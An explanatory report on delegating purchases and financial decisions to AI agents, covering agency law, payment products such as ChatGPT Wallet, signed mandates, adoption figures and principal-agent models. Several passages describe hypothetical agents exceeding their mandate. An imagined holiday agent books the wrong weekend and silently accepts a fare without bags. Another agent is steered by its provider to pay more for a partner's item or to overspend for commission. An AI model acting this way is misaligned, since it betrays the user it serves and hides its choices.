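# Delegating economic decisions to autonomous agents: responsibility, trust and the loss of understanding

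## What does it mean to hand an economic decision to someone or something else?

Delegation means giving another party the authority to make a choice on one's behalf. Whoever gives the authority is the principal, and whoever or whatever receives it is the delegate. Much of economic life depends on delegation. Couples leave the savings to whichever spouse is better with money, investors let fund managers pick shares, and companies let a purchasing department choose suppliers. In the mid-2020s, technology companies began to offer a new kind of delegate, the AI agent. This is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts in the world, for example by comparing flights, then booking and paying for one.

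Lawyers define "agent" more strictly than computer scientists do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of common-law rules that American courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, and the principal can normally end it just by telling the agent. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), an agent can also affect the principal's legal relations, so when a buyer's agent signs, the buyer owes the money. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) define an AI agent as an artificial entity that changes its environment in line with an objective, and they warn against treating it as the equivalent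 of a human agent. Software does not agree to anything, so an AI agent fits the legal definition badly even when it does an agent's work.

### Advice, execution and finished services

A person who asks an adviser whether to refinance a mortgage keeps the decision. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) tried to measure where people draw the line between seeking advice and delegating. They sorted users' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini by how much authority the user gave away. "Should I refinance?" counts as a request for help with a decision. "Transfer £500 to John via PayPal" asks for action, but the user has already chosen the amount, the recipient and the payment method. Only a request such as "Find the best savings account and move my money" also leaves a choice to the system.

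Among 6,304 users in the United States and India, requests for action of any kind made up 0.3% of American and 0.1% of Indian chatbot conversations about financial services. Requests that delegated the decision itself rounded to zero in both countries. These figures are a poor guide to what people would delegate today, because the users were paid volunteers and the conversations date from August to October 2025, when a chatbot could seldom move anyone's money. Real examples of delegated decisions were also so scarce that 96% of the examples the researchers used to train their classifier for that category were synthetic.

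Advice is harder to distinguish from delegation when the adviser also draws up the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a 1997 distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever holds the information and the initiative. Suppose a system shortlists three suppliers out of forty and a manager approves one of them. The manager has formal authority, but their signature is weak evidence of who decided, because the system had already ruled out thirty-seven firms that the manager never saw.

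A person can delegate a task without delegating any decision. A standing order, by which a bank pays a fixed sum to the same account on the same day each month, leaves the bank nothing to choose. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi called this closed delegation, because the principal specifies the task completely and expects only that someone will carry it out. In open delegation, the principal specifies a result and lets the delegate decide how to achieve it. They say a delegate has discretion when the principal has left it some decision about the task. That decision may concern timing as well as method. "Sell if the price falls below $40" is nearly closed, though the delegate must still check the price, while "sell when the moment is right" lets the delegate decide what condition should trigger the sale.

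People seem to make a similar separation. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI system should do and where authority over consequential decisions should stay. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, also distinguishes an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. A purchasing agent might have authority over every order below $500 and still work with a clerk watching each one.

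Buying a finished service is harder to tell apart from delegation, because the seller makes decisions that spare the buyer trouble. A tour operator who sells a package holiday has chosen the flights and the hotel. But the operator chose them in advance and on its own account, and the customer then accepts or refuses a trip with a stated price and dates. If the hotel is not the one in the brochure, the customer can cite the brochure as evidence. The operator has no duty to look for a better deal elsewhere, whereas an agent must put the principal's interests first. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent also needs the principal's consent to act as the other party to the transaction, as a seller does.

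### From the direct debit to the AI agent

The older delegates differ mainly in how much discretion they have. With a direct debit, the customer chooses which company may collect money and can cancel the arrangement; only the size of each bill varies. An investor in an index fund chooses the index, how much to invest, and when to buy or sell, and the fund holds the shares in that index. A robo-adviser, an online service that assigns clients to portfolios by questionnaire, chooses the mix of funds and adjusts it as prices move, but the client still sets the goal, the acceptable risk and the amount to pay in. A trading algorithm sets the timing, price and size of individual orders, often too fast for anyone to approve each one, while the firm that runs it decides the strategy, the markets and the loss at which the program must stop.

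A human broker with a discretionary mandate ranks above all of these, although the profession is much older than the software. The broker buys and sells without asking the client first. The client decides the aims, the acceptable risk, any investments to exclude and whether to keep the broker.

A principal who delegates to an AI agent may decide only a purpose and a budget. Providers do not usually allow this much delegation yet. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) describes a payment service in which the user approves every purchase with a security check, though OpenAI expects users to later approve whole classes of purchases in advance.

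Clients already give brokers wide discretion, and software already trades unsupervised, but giving software an instruction as open as a broker's is new. Falcone and Castelfranchi explained early on that people would want to do this because a principal often cannot specify a task fully, since doing it well takes local and up-to-date knowledge that the principal lacks. They also noted that the better a delegate is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the more likely the result is to differ from what the principal expected.

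Some instructions are incomplete because the principal has not yet formed the relevant preferences. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) distinguishes preferences that a user can state beforehand from those that form only as the user looks at the options or lives with the result. Preferences about printer ink are of the first kind, while those about holidays are largely of the second, since many people find out that they mind a long ride to the beach when they see the hotel on a map. Better prompting will not fully solve this problem. An agent that does the browsing for the user may remove the occasion on which the preference would have formed.

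The agent must still fill the gaps, and it does so with choices that nobody wrote down in advance. A robo-adviser's rules, by contrast, are in a document or program that its staff can consult. In a case that Riedl and Desai cite, a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, and the problem was its judgement of what groceries are worth. Human agents fill gaps too, and the law gives them implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of an assistant who has $100 to get a document delivered by ten in the morning. The assistant may reasonably pay a courier $95 instead of paying the post office $75 if the post has been unreliable lately, but an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. That penalty gives a person a reason to be careful with unstated limits, but software cannot bear it.

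The relationship also includes a third party, the provider, which is the company that builds or operates the agent. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it at $450 from another seller because the provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn of the lower price. Providers could arrange this by ordinary technical means, because they routinely supplement what the user types with instructions the user does not see. OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked the platform's and the developer's instructions above the user's. A brokerage firm similarly stands between a client and an individual broker, but a human agent who took a secret benefit in this way would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai argue that developers have so far trained their models for helpfulness,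 honesty and harmlessness without treating loyalty to the user as a separate requirement.

### The $5,000 holiday

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, illustrates these difficulties with an imagined case in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026). Someone asks an AI agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel forty minutes from the beach. It then accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags from the fare. The user had authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman comments, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The case comes from an opinion article and isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it is useful because it shows how delegation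 can go wrong without theft or a payment failure.

It also combines faults of different kinds. If the family gave the dates, booking the wrong weekend breaches a plain instruction, and a human agent who did so would have acted outside the mandate, the instruction that sets what a delegate may decide and for what purpose. The hotel is less clear. If nobody mentioned the beach, whether the choice was a fault depends on what a reasonable delegate would have understood from the words "family holiday". The bags are the most debatable, because a cheaper fare without luggage suits some families. All three bookings pass the same check at payment, that the sum is within the limit.

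People who ask who answers for the trip may be asking about moral responsibility, liability or accountability. Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Liability is a legal duty to bear or make good a loss, and it does not require blame. According to the American Law Institute, employers are liable for the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it. A parent who approved the bookings without reading them may deserve some blame but owe nobody any money. The provider might have to refund the flights under its contract even if it was not careless, or it might produce a complete record of the agent's steps and refund nothing.

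*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability in delegation. This is often a fair description of delegation between people, but it is much less certain that a principal can transfer any responsibility to software. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where blame for a harm seems fitting but nobody meets the conditions for it.

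Trust is the willingness to depend on a delegate whose conduct one cannot fully check, and reliance is depending on a delegate in practice. Falcone and Castelfranchi separate the beliefs that make a delegate look dependable, such as that it can do the task and will do it in time, from the decision to rely on it, by which the principal stops planning to do the task personally. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. A traveller may rely on the only airline that serves an island without trusting it much, and a person may trust a cousin's judgment about shares but never give the cousin money to invest. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the delegate is at the task. Tomašev and colleagues add that principals also need an accurate view of their own abilities, since the alternative is usually to do the job themselves. They also classify tasks by how easily someone can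 verify the result and undo it. Wagman's holiday was hard to verify and hard to undo, because the family could not fully judge a hotel before arriving and the flights were nonrefundable.

To understand a decision is to be able to explain why the delegate made it, predict what would have changed it, and make or repair it oneself. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, asks that users be able to reconstruct what an agent did, under whose authority and for which purpose, but expressly does not ask that they know how the system works inside. Mateescu also worries that repeated delegation may weaken people's ability to make or repair decisions themselves. Losing an ability through lack of use is usually called deskilling. Falcone and Castelfranchi had earlier pointed out that when a principal does not know how the delegate goes about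 a task, and the delegate does not know what the task is part of, the two can carry out a plan that nobody knows in full. For example, a family may know why it needs to travel on a particular weekend, while the agent that books the trip has only the fares.

Suppose the family wants to know what went wrong. They might ask what permission allowed the agent to pay, and whether it was worth delegating a holiday that two adults could have planned in an evening. They would also want to know how often agents make this kind of mistake with other people's money, and why they had expected better. One parent may feel guilty and the other may not, and someone has to bear the cost of the flights. If they keep delegating for ten years, they may no longer be able to plan a trip themselves, or to notice from a summary on a phone that the weekend is wrong. The airline also had an agent, and its managers may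 be no better able than the family to explain why that agent made its offer.

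## What can AI agents buy and decide today, and how are they given permission?

By late November 2026, an AI agent could search for a product, choose one and fill in the checkout page. In OpenAI's service, which had received the most publicity, a person then had to approve the payment. A few other services let an agent spend without asking, within a limit the user had set. People made very few purchases through either kind of agent.

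### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI first let people buy goods inside ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, with a feature called Instant Checkout. Fortune (2025) reported that subscribers could pay with the card they used for their subscription. According to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*, Americans could at first buy single items from Etsy sellers, and OpenAI promised to add more than a million merchants that use Shopify. The user searched for a product, tapped "Buy", and confirmed the order, delivery and payment details. ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant, who could accept or decline it.

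The user made nearly every decision here, but ChatGPT influenced the choice by listing some products and sellers first. OpenAI said in its announcement that it did not favour Instant Checkout items in product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each one had Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience. That may be true, but merchants with Instant Checkout also paid OpenAI a fee on each sale, and shoppers could not easily tell why one seller was listed above another.

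*Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that merchants thought the fee of 4% of the sale was too high, that the process was prone to errors, and that OpenAI retired it in March 2026. OpenAI turned instead to merchants' own applications and to helping users find products, according to *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (Khaama Press, 2026).

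In June 2026 Visa announced that agents in OpenAI's products would be able to pay with Visa cards. Ortutay and Sweet wrote that Visa had already embedded its network in ChatGPT. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that agents would in principle be able to buy at more than 175 million merchant locations, but that there was no launch date, price or product. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, the companies planned spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval rules but did not know what users would see.

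On 13 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first, it is available only to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who use it through personal agents that OpenAI calls dots (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI takes no share of the purchases for now (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026).

### One purchase, step by step

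Suppose a user wants wireless headphones for less than $150, an example that Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave in June. The user must first add a card through a secure form, never by typing the number into the chat, and the bank may ask for a one-time verification, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*. Virtual cards are excluded and a Chase customer must be the primary account holder, according to Tyagi's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*.

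The agent then looks for headphones, picks a pair and prepares the checkout page. It uses nearly all of its discretion in this step. A $60 pair and a $149 pair both satisfy the instruction, so the agent has to decide whether the user would prefer better sound or saving $89.

According to Tyagi, the user then sees an approval screen showing the merchant, the items, the total, the card, and any available delivery or recurring-payment terms. These details let the user catch a wrong colour or an unwanted subscription. The screen does not show the headphones that the agent rejected, so the user is in much the same position as the manager in the last section who approved one supplier from a shortlist. The user can still ask about the others or look for them, but doing so uses up some of the time that the agent saved.

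The user approves the purchase with a fingerprint, Face ID or a similar check. This is good evidence of who approved it, but it doesn't show how carefully they read the screen.

The payment network now issues a payment token, which The Paypers describes as a substitute for the card details, with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The network charges the real card, but neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number. Business Today adds that each token works only once, so a thief who later stole one from the shop's records would gain little. Under Instant Checkout, a token was also valid only for a specific amount and merchant, and Visa says it binds the tokens in its OpenAI partnership to specific agents and uses. These measures protect against theft and overcharging, but they don't stop the agent from buying bad headphones.

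Tokens also let OpenAI try again after merchants showed little interest in Instant Checkout. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI passed payment details to the merchant or its payment company, and one of them had to build a connection to receive them. A ChatGPT Wallet token goes into the card fields of an ordinary checkout page, so neither has to build one.

Finally, the approval creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy. Even after the user approves the payment, the bank can refuse the charge, and CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) warns that only the merchant can confirm that the order has gone through. If the headphones arrive broken, the user can dispute the charge as with any other card purchase.

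Business Today also reported that users can already set spending limits or authorise some recurring purchases in advance. This seems to be a mistake, because OpenAI says that every purchase requires a security check, and Tyagi lists advance authorisation among the features missing from the launch. OpenAI does intend to add it. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the eventual goal is to give the agents more control, and OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases by amount, category or period. Meta's assistant, Muse, also asks for approval of each purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

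### Sellers can refuse

An agent with the user's permission still can't buy from a seller that blocks it, and some sellers block agents by accident. Retailers have spent years training their systems to stop automated checkouts, because bots buy up scarce goods and test stolen cards. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) points out that retailers must now separate the bots they want from the ones they don't. OpenAI recommends that they recognise Web Bot Auth, a method in which agents sign their requests so that websites can verify where they come from. Even then, a fraud system may decline an unusual purchase.

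Other sellers block agents on purpose. United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would stop agents from booking tickets. Constantin reports that Amazon stops them from buying on its site and that the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan also block them. Engadget adds Delta to the list. An agent that cannot book with United might leave United's flights out of its comparison, and the family would then approve the best fare among the airlines that admit agents, thinking it was the best fare available.

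### Agents that do not ask each time

PayBox allows more delegation than ChatGPT Wallet. The payments company MoonPay launched this wallet in July 2026 for users of Claude and ChatGPT. Users can limit an agent to purchases under $100 or require a notification before any purchase (Fortune, 2026). If they set only the limit, the agent can choose and buy without anyone checking. The trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase also offer tools for giving agents money to shop with.

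PayBox relies on an open protocol called x402. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes x402 as a way to pay over the web in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that usually track the value of a currency such as the dollar. MoonPay does not have to approve each transaction, whereas the bank and the network assess every card charge. Gong expects experiments with agents to move fastest in decentralised finance, where people trade through programs on public ledgers and software can control an account directly. In conventional finance, an agent can trade only after someone has opened an account, passed identity checks and settled who is liable. Gong does not claim that this difference makes decentralised finance safer.

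The best example in business purchasing has been announced but is not yet available. Mastercard has said that agents will be able to buy services for companies. Ortutay and Sweet give its example of a coffee shop owner who wants an advertising campaign for a launch and authorises an agent to buy what the campaign needs from web and advertising companies. This would be a demanding form of open delegation, since the agent would have to decide how to split the budget and which suppliers to use, and the owner may not know what a reasonable advertising rate is. Axios reports that Visa and OpenAI have also talked about agents paying business invoices, which would require much less judgement because the company has already chosen the supplier and owes the money. The two companies also suggest that coding agents could buy computing power for themselves within limits the user sets.

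Investment firms have used trading software for decades, so it is easy to overstate what AI agents have added. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article from the professional body for investment managers, discusses AlphaGPT, a system that Man Group confirmed in mid-2025 that it had deployed. AlphaGPT comes up with trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past prices. These are research steps that don't commit clients' money. The article also mentions that BlackRock's Aladdin platform runs risk analysis and rebalancing across more than $21 trillion in assets, but that is the total the platform covers, not the amount AI agents control.

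When a system trades by itself, people give it permission by setting its limits, as they already do with older trading algorithms. A PayBox user who sets a $100 limit does something similar with far less at stake.

### What a signed mandate can prove

When nobody approves each purchase, a shop or bank needs other evidence that the customer wanted it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is one attempt to supply this evidence. As Wagman explains, it records what a user asked for and approved in mandates, which are digitally signed files. The signer creates the signature from the file's text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody later changes "$500" to "$600" in the file, the check fails.

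A user can give approval before or after the agent chooses what to buy, and the timing affects how useful the record is. With live approval, the user approves a particular purchase that the agent has chosen, such as two seats on a named flight at a stated price. With advance approval, the user approves an instruction, such as "flights to Lisbon in May for under $400", and the agent later buys something that fits. The record of a live approval contains the agent's choice, but the record of an advance approval contains only the conditions that the choice had to meet, so someone has to check the purchase against them afterwards.

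Suppose a parent approved each booking for the $5,000 family holiday on a phone, with the flight dates on the screen. The record would prove that the parent approved the wrong weekend. Someone would also need to have kept the family's original message to show whether the agent misread it or the family typed the wrong date.

Suppose the parent approved the whole trip in advance. If the signed instruction included the dates, anyone could compare them with the tickets and see that the agent had exceeded its mandate. Such a record is most useful for this kind of check. If the parent had signed only "a family holiday, up to $5,000", the same flights would be within the mandate. The hotel forty minutes from the beach and the fare without checked bags would be within it in either case, because neither instruction mentions the beach or bags.

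Wagman says that permissions in practice still centre on price, timing and product features, and wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the compromises they would accept and when the agent must ask. One of her examples is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." This rule would have made the agent stop before buying the family's flights, and a parent might then have noticed the weekend. It is easy to check because a fare's terms normally state whether the airline will refund it. "Near the beach" is harder to check unless someone specifies a distance. A mandate also cannot include a preference that the family would have discovered only by looking at the map.

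Loyalty is even harder to prove. If a booking site had paid the provider to favour the hotel, the signed mandate would be identical to one for an honest choice, and its signature would be just as valid. An investigator could detect the favour only by knowing which hotels the agent had considered and what commercial deals the provider had made. Gong argues that financial markets will need broader records like these, showing who authorised the action, which counterparty the agent selected, whether the service was delivered and how to reconstruct the action later.

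Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would settle disputes about agents by asking, as usual, whether the customer meant to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. He accepted that even if both answers were yes, "something happened in the middle" could still have caused a problem. Visa is changing its tokens and the data it collects to deal with such cases, but who must bear the loss is a legal question that better data would not settle.

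### How much people use them

Figures on the popularity of AI assistants do not measure how often people delegate decisions to them. OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that many of them research products with it. A Visa executive told Axios that what users learn from language models influences more than one in five transactions. Both claims concern advice, and both come from companies that hope to profit from agents' purchases.

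Counts of completed orders are much smaller. In the busiest week of October 2026, around Halloween, agents booked four Uber rides and placed 500 Uber Eats orders, according to etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026). Uber handled about 320 million rides and orders that week, so agents accounted for roughly one in 635,000. DoorDash, another delivery company, said it had received a few hundred orders through agents. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called agents' share of bookings negligible. Meanwhile, Meta claimed more than 10 million users for Muse.

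The companies did these counts themselves and may have missed some agents, because an agent that operates an ordinary browser from a customer's own account can look a lot like the customer. Still, the conclusion would not change much unless Uber had missed nearly all of them. The Halloween figures also predate the launch of ChatGPT Wallet, so they cannot show whether a safer way to pay makes people more willing to use agents. In July, a Fortune article about PayBox described purchases by agents as growing fast but still a tiny percentage of online commerce.

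Consumer banking looks similar, with Bilal and colleagues finding almost no delegated decisions there. Financial firms automate far more. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 75% of the British financial firms surveyed were using AI and 55% of their reported uses involved some automated decision-making, though only a small share of the uses were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of the agents in this section, and these percentages don't show how much money depended on each use.

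The numbers at Uber may be low because an agent can save little time. The company says that booking a ride in its app takes 50 seconds on average and reordering a favourite meal takes 90. A holiday takes much longer to arrange, so an agent could save more time, but Chesky says of Airbnb that many people like to research their trips and do not want to hand that part over.

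## When does it pay to hand over a decision?

Handing over a decision is worthwhile when the delegate's knowledge, or the time the principal saves, is worth more than the harm from the delegate's own aims and mistakes. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem. In 1973 Stephen Ross asked what fee a principal should offer an agent who has different preferences and cannot be watched at every step. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied the idea to companies. A manager who owns a tenth of the shares bears only ten cents of each dollar the company spends on a grander office, so the manager will want a grander office than the other shareholders do. Jensen and Meckling counted as costs what the shareholders spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on showing good faith, and the remaining loss from decisions that still favor the manager.

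Much of the later theory was about pay. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view in which employees have several tasks and firms also use non-financial instruments. He had studied one such instrument early on in *On The Theory of Delegation*, where the principal chooses only which decisions the delegate may take and makes no payment that depends on the result. This model fits AI agents rather well, since a PayBox user can set a spending limit but cannot usefully offer the software a bonus.

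### A spending limit, worked through

The coffee shop owner from the last section wants an advertising campaign but doesn't know how much to spend. Suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and an AI agent can work it out exactly from local advertising rates. The agent also has a bias, meaning that its preferred choice differs from the owner's in a consistent direction. It would always spend $300 more than the right amount.

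Economists often measure the damage by squaring the miss, so that a $200 miss is four times as bad as a $100 miss, and spending too little is as bad as spending too much by the same amount. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the canonical set-up and traces it to Holmström and to a 1991 paper by Melumad and Shibano. The arithmetic is easier in units of $1,000, so that the right sum, θ, lies between 0 and 1 and the bias, b, is 0.3.

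If the owner decides alone, she must pick one figure without knowing θ. Her average loss is the variance of θ plus the squared distance between her figure and the average of θ. Her best choice is therefore the average, $500, which leaves only the variance, 1/12, or about 0.083.

If she lets the agent spend whatever it likes, it always chooses θ + b. It misses by b every time, so the loss is b², or 0.090. That is slightly worse than deciding alone, where she loses 1/12, or about 0.083, because she doesn't know θ. Free delegation would be better only if the bias were below about $289, because the square of 0.289 is about 1/12.

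Now suppose she sets a cap, c, of at least b. The agent spends θ + b when the cap allows it and otherwise spends c, so the cap binds whenever θ is above c − b. Her average loss becomes:

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The term b²(c − b) comes from purchases under the cap, and the rest comes from purchases that the cap limits. A small increase in the cap changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With that cap the loss is b² − (4/3)b³. For a bias of $300 the best cap is $700, and the loss falls to 0.054.

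| What the owner does | Average squared loss | Its square root, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone and spends $500 | 0.083 | $289 |
| Lets the agent spend freely | 0.090 | $300 |
| Caps the agent at $1,000 | 0.072 | $268 |
| Caps the agent at $700 | 0.054 | $232 |

The cap makes delegation worthwhile because it removes the agent's discretion only where that discretion does more harm than good. If the right sum is $200, the agent spends $500 and the cap makes no difference. If the right sum is above $400, the agent reaches the cap and spends $700. The right sums in that range run from $400 to $1,000 and average $700, so the owner would also have chosen $700 if she knew only that the agent would otherwise spend more than that. When the agent spends less than the cap, she has good reason to think the right sum is low, because the agent's own choice is never too low.

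Even a cap of $1,000, which rules out only sums that could never be right, makes delegation better than deciding alone. The best cap falls as the bias grows. At a bias of $500, the best cap is $500. The agent always wants to spend at least that much, so it always spends $500, which is what the owner would have chosen without it. He and colleagues report from earlier work that, under a regularity condition on how likely the different right sums are, no more elaborate rule does better than a range of permitted amounts unless the principal can also use payments. The even spread in this example meets that condition.

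### Time, effort and bargaining

These calculations leave out the value of the owner's time, and saving time may be her main reason for wanting an agent. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to use AI agents to improve decisions they would otherwise make badly, but also to make decisions of similar or even lower quality with much less effort. They focus on transaction costs, which are the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. In the example, free delegation was only 0.007 worse than deciding alone, so an owner who places even a modest value on her time might delegate without a cap.

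If she could learn the right sum by spending an afternoon phoning local newspapers, she would weigh that afternoon against the loss of 0.054 from delegating under the best cap. Whether to delegate would then depend as much on how busy she is as on how good the agent is.

By reducing the effort required, agents also make some tasks worth attempting for the first time. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that begins negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027, which few people would have the patience to do. But extra effort can lose its value when everyone can make it. They cite firms that now receive several times as many job applications as in earlier years because applying has become easier. Each applicant may gain from using the software, but employers find it harder to choose among them.

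In bargaining, a principal can benefit from a delegate whose aims differ from their own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall an old result that a principal often does better by sending someone less desperate for a deal. Human negotiators with exactly the right degree of stubbornness are hard to find, but a developer could in theory choose an AI agent's preferences freely. If both sides choose very stubborn agents, though, they may fail to reach a deal that would have benefited both.

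### Authority and effort

The coffee shop example assumes that the delegate already has the information. Often the delegate has to work to get it, and one who expects to be overruled has less reason to do so. Aghion and Tirole argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that giving a subordinate more real authority, such as the system's control over the shortlist of suppliers, encourages initiative but reduces the principal's control.

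*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a firm that can give the final say to an AI or to a human manager. The AI finds the firm's best project with a fixed probability and at no extra cost. The manager has to work to find out what the projects are worth, and would then choose one that suits the manager better than the firm's best project does. If the AI has authority, the manager's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the manager is tempted to work less.

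In the simplest version of their model, this effect can cancel the AI's benefits. Suppose the manager's favourite project is worth 90% as much to the firm as the best one. Without an AI, the manager works hard enough to find it every time, and the firm gets 0.90. If the firm instead gives authority to an AI that finds the best project 80% of the time, the manager's chance of finding anything falls to 20%, and the firm gets 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.20 × 0.90), or about 0.84. The firm gains only if the AI succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

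Athey and colleagues show that a firm that wants its manager to keep working might choose a less reliable AI than it could have, or one that recommends projects the manager dislikes. The result depends on how strongly the manager's effort responds to the choice of AI, and the calculation does not count any wages the firm might save. If the manager's aims differ enough from the firm's, the firm does better by letting the AI decide, however hard the manager would have worked.

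An employee may also delegate a task when the firm has not chosen to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. In its illustrative figures, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the firm. If the worker gives the task to the AI without checking, the extra failures lose the worker 1.4 units on average. The worker will still hand the task over if doing so saves effort worth 2 units. The firm loses 2.6 units from the extra failures but saves only 0.6, because it bears three-tenths of the worker's effort, so it is 2 units worse off.

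A better AI can leave the firm worse off. Suppose a worker is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile, and doing the task by hand takes effort worth 1.2 units. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 67%, the expected loss from delegating falls to 1.12 units, less than the effort saved, so the worker delegates. The task now succeeds 67% of the time instead of 75%, even though the worker has judged the AI correctly. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much even more often, while those who are good at checking can become more valuable to the firm than they were before.

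### What changes when the delegate is software

A firm can motivate a broker with a share of the profits, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents get no utility from money, even if programmed to pursue it. Incentive pay can therefore work only through the provider, which might change the agent to earn more. Athey and colleagues note that effort is no appreciable burden to an AI and that it need not be averse to risk, so nobody has to pay it extra for working hard or accepting an uncertain reward. The difficulty is giving it the right objective.

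Economists see a similar problem in contracts. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't settle what the parties should do in every circumstance. Hadfield and Koh compare this with training an AI through rewards, since no developer can specify the right reward for every situation. Agents may pursue some goal very effectively, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". People fill the gaps partly through shared norms, and they have a reason to behave well if they hope to keep the relationship. An AI agent might learn the norms, but it doesn't fear losing a client as a broker does.

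The user's instruction is another incomplete contract, as in the holiday hotel example. Shahidi and colleagues expect better models to misread fewer instructions, but users may still leave out preferences they cannot put into words. This affects which decisions are worth delegating. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how soon it sells, and can explain how to balance the two in a sentence. A buyer may also care about light, parks, the age of the building and the number of bedrooms, and that balance is much harder to explain.

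The provider is a second principal because it also instructs the agent, and it has its own interests, such as the deal with a seller in Riedl and Desai's example. A commission could produce the bias in the coffee shop example. Suppose the provider earns a percentage of whatever the owner spends and trains its agent to balance that income against her loss. If a is the amount spent and k is the weight on the commission, the agent chooses a to minimise (a − θ)² − ka, which gives a = θ + k/2. When k is 0.6, the agent overspends by $300 whatever the right sum is, and the owner cannot see k.

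The provider has less reason to do this if customers would notice and leave, or if the law gave it a duty of loyalty to them. But the coffee shop owner delegated because she didn't know what a campaign should cost, so she would struggle to notice. The risk also depends on who supplies the agent. A shopping platform may lend its visitors an agent, which Shahidi and colleagues call a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend out. It works smoothly on that platform but may steer people towards what the platform wants to sell, or never look at other sites. An agent that users bring with them can compare platforms and should act more in their interest, but the platforms may give it worse access. Shahidi and colleagues also expect that some agents may be free and funded by advertising, in which case advertisers could influence what the agents do too.

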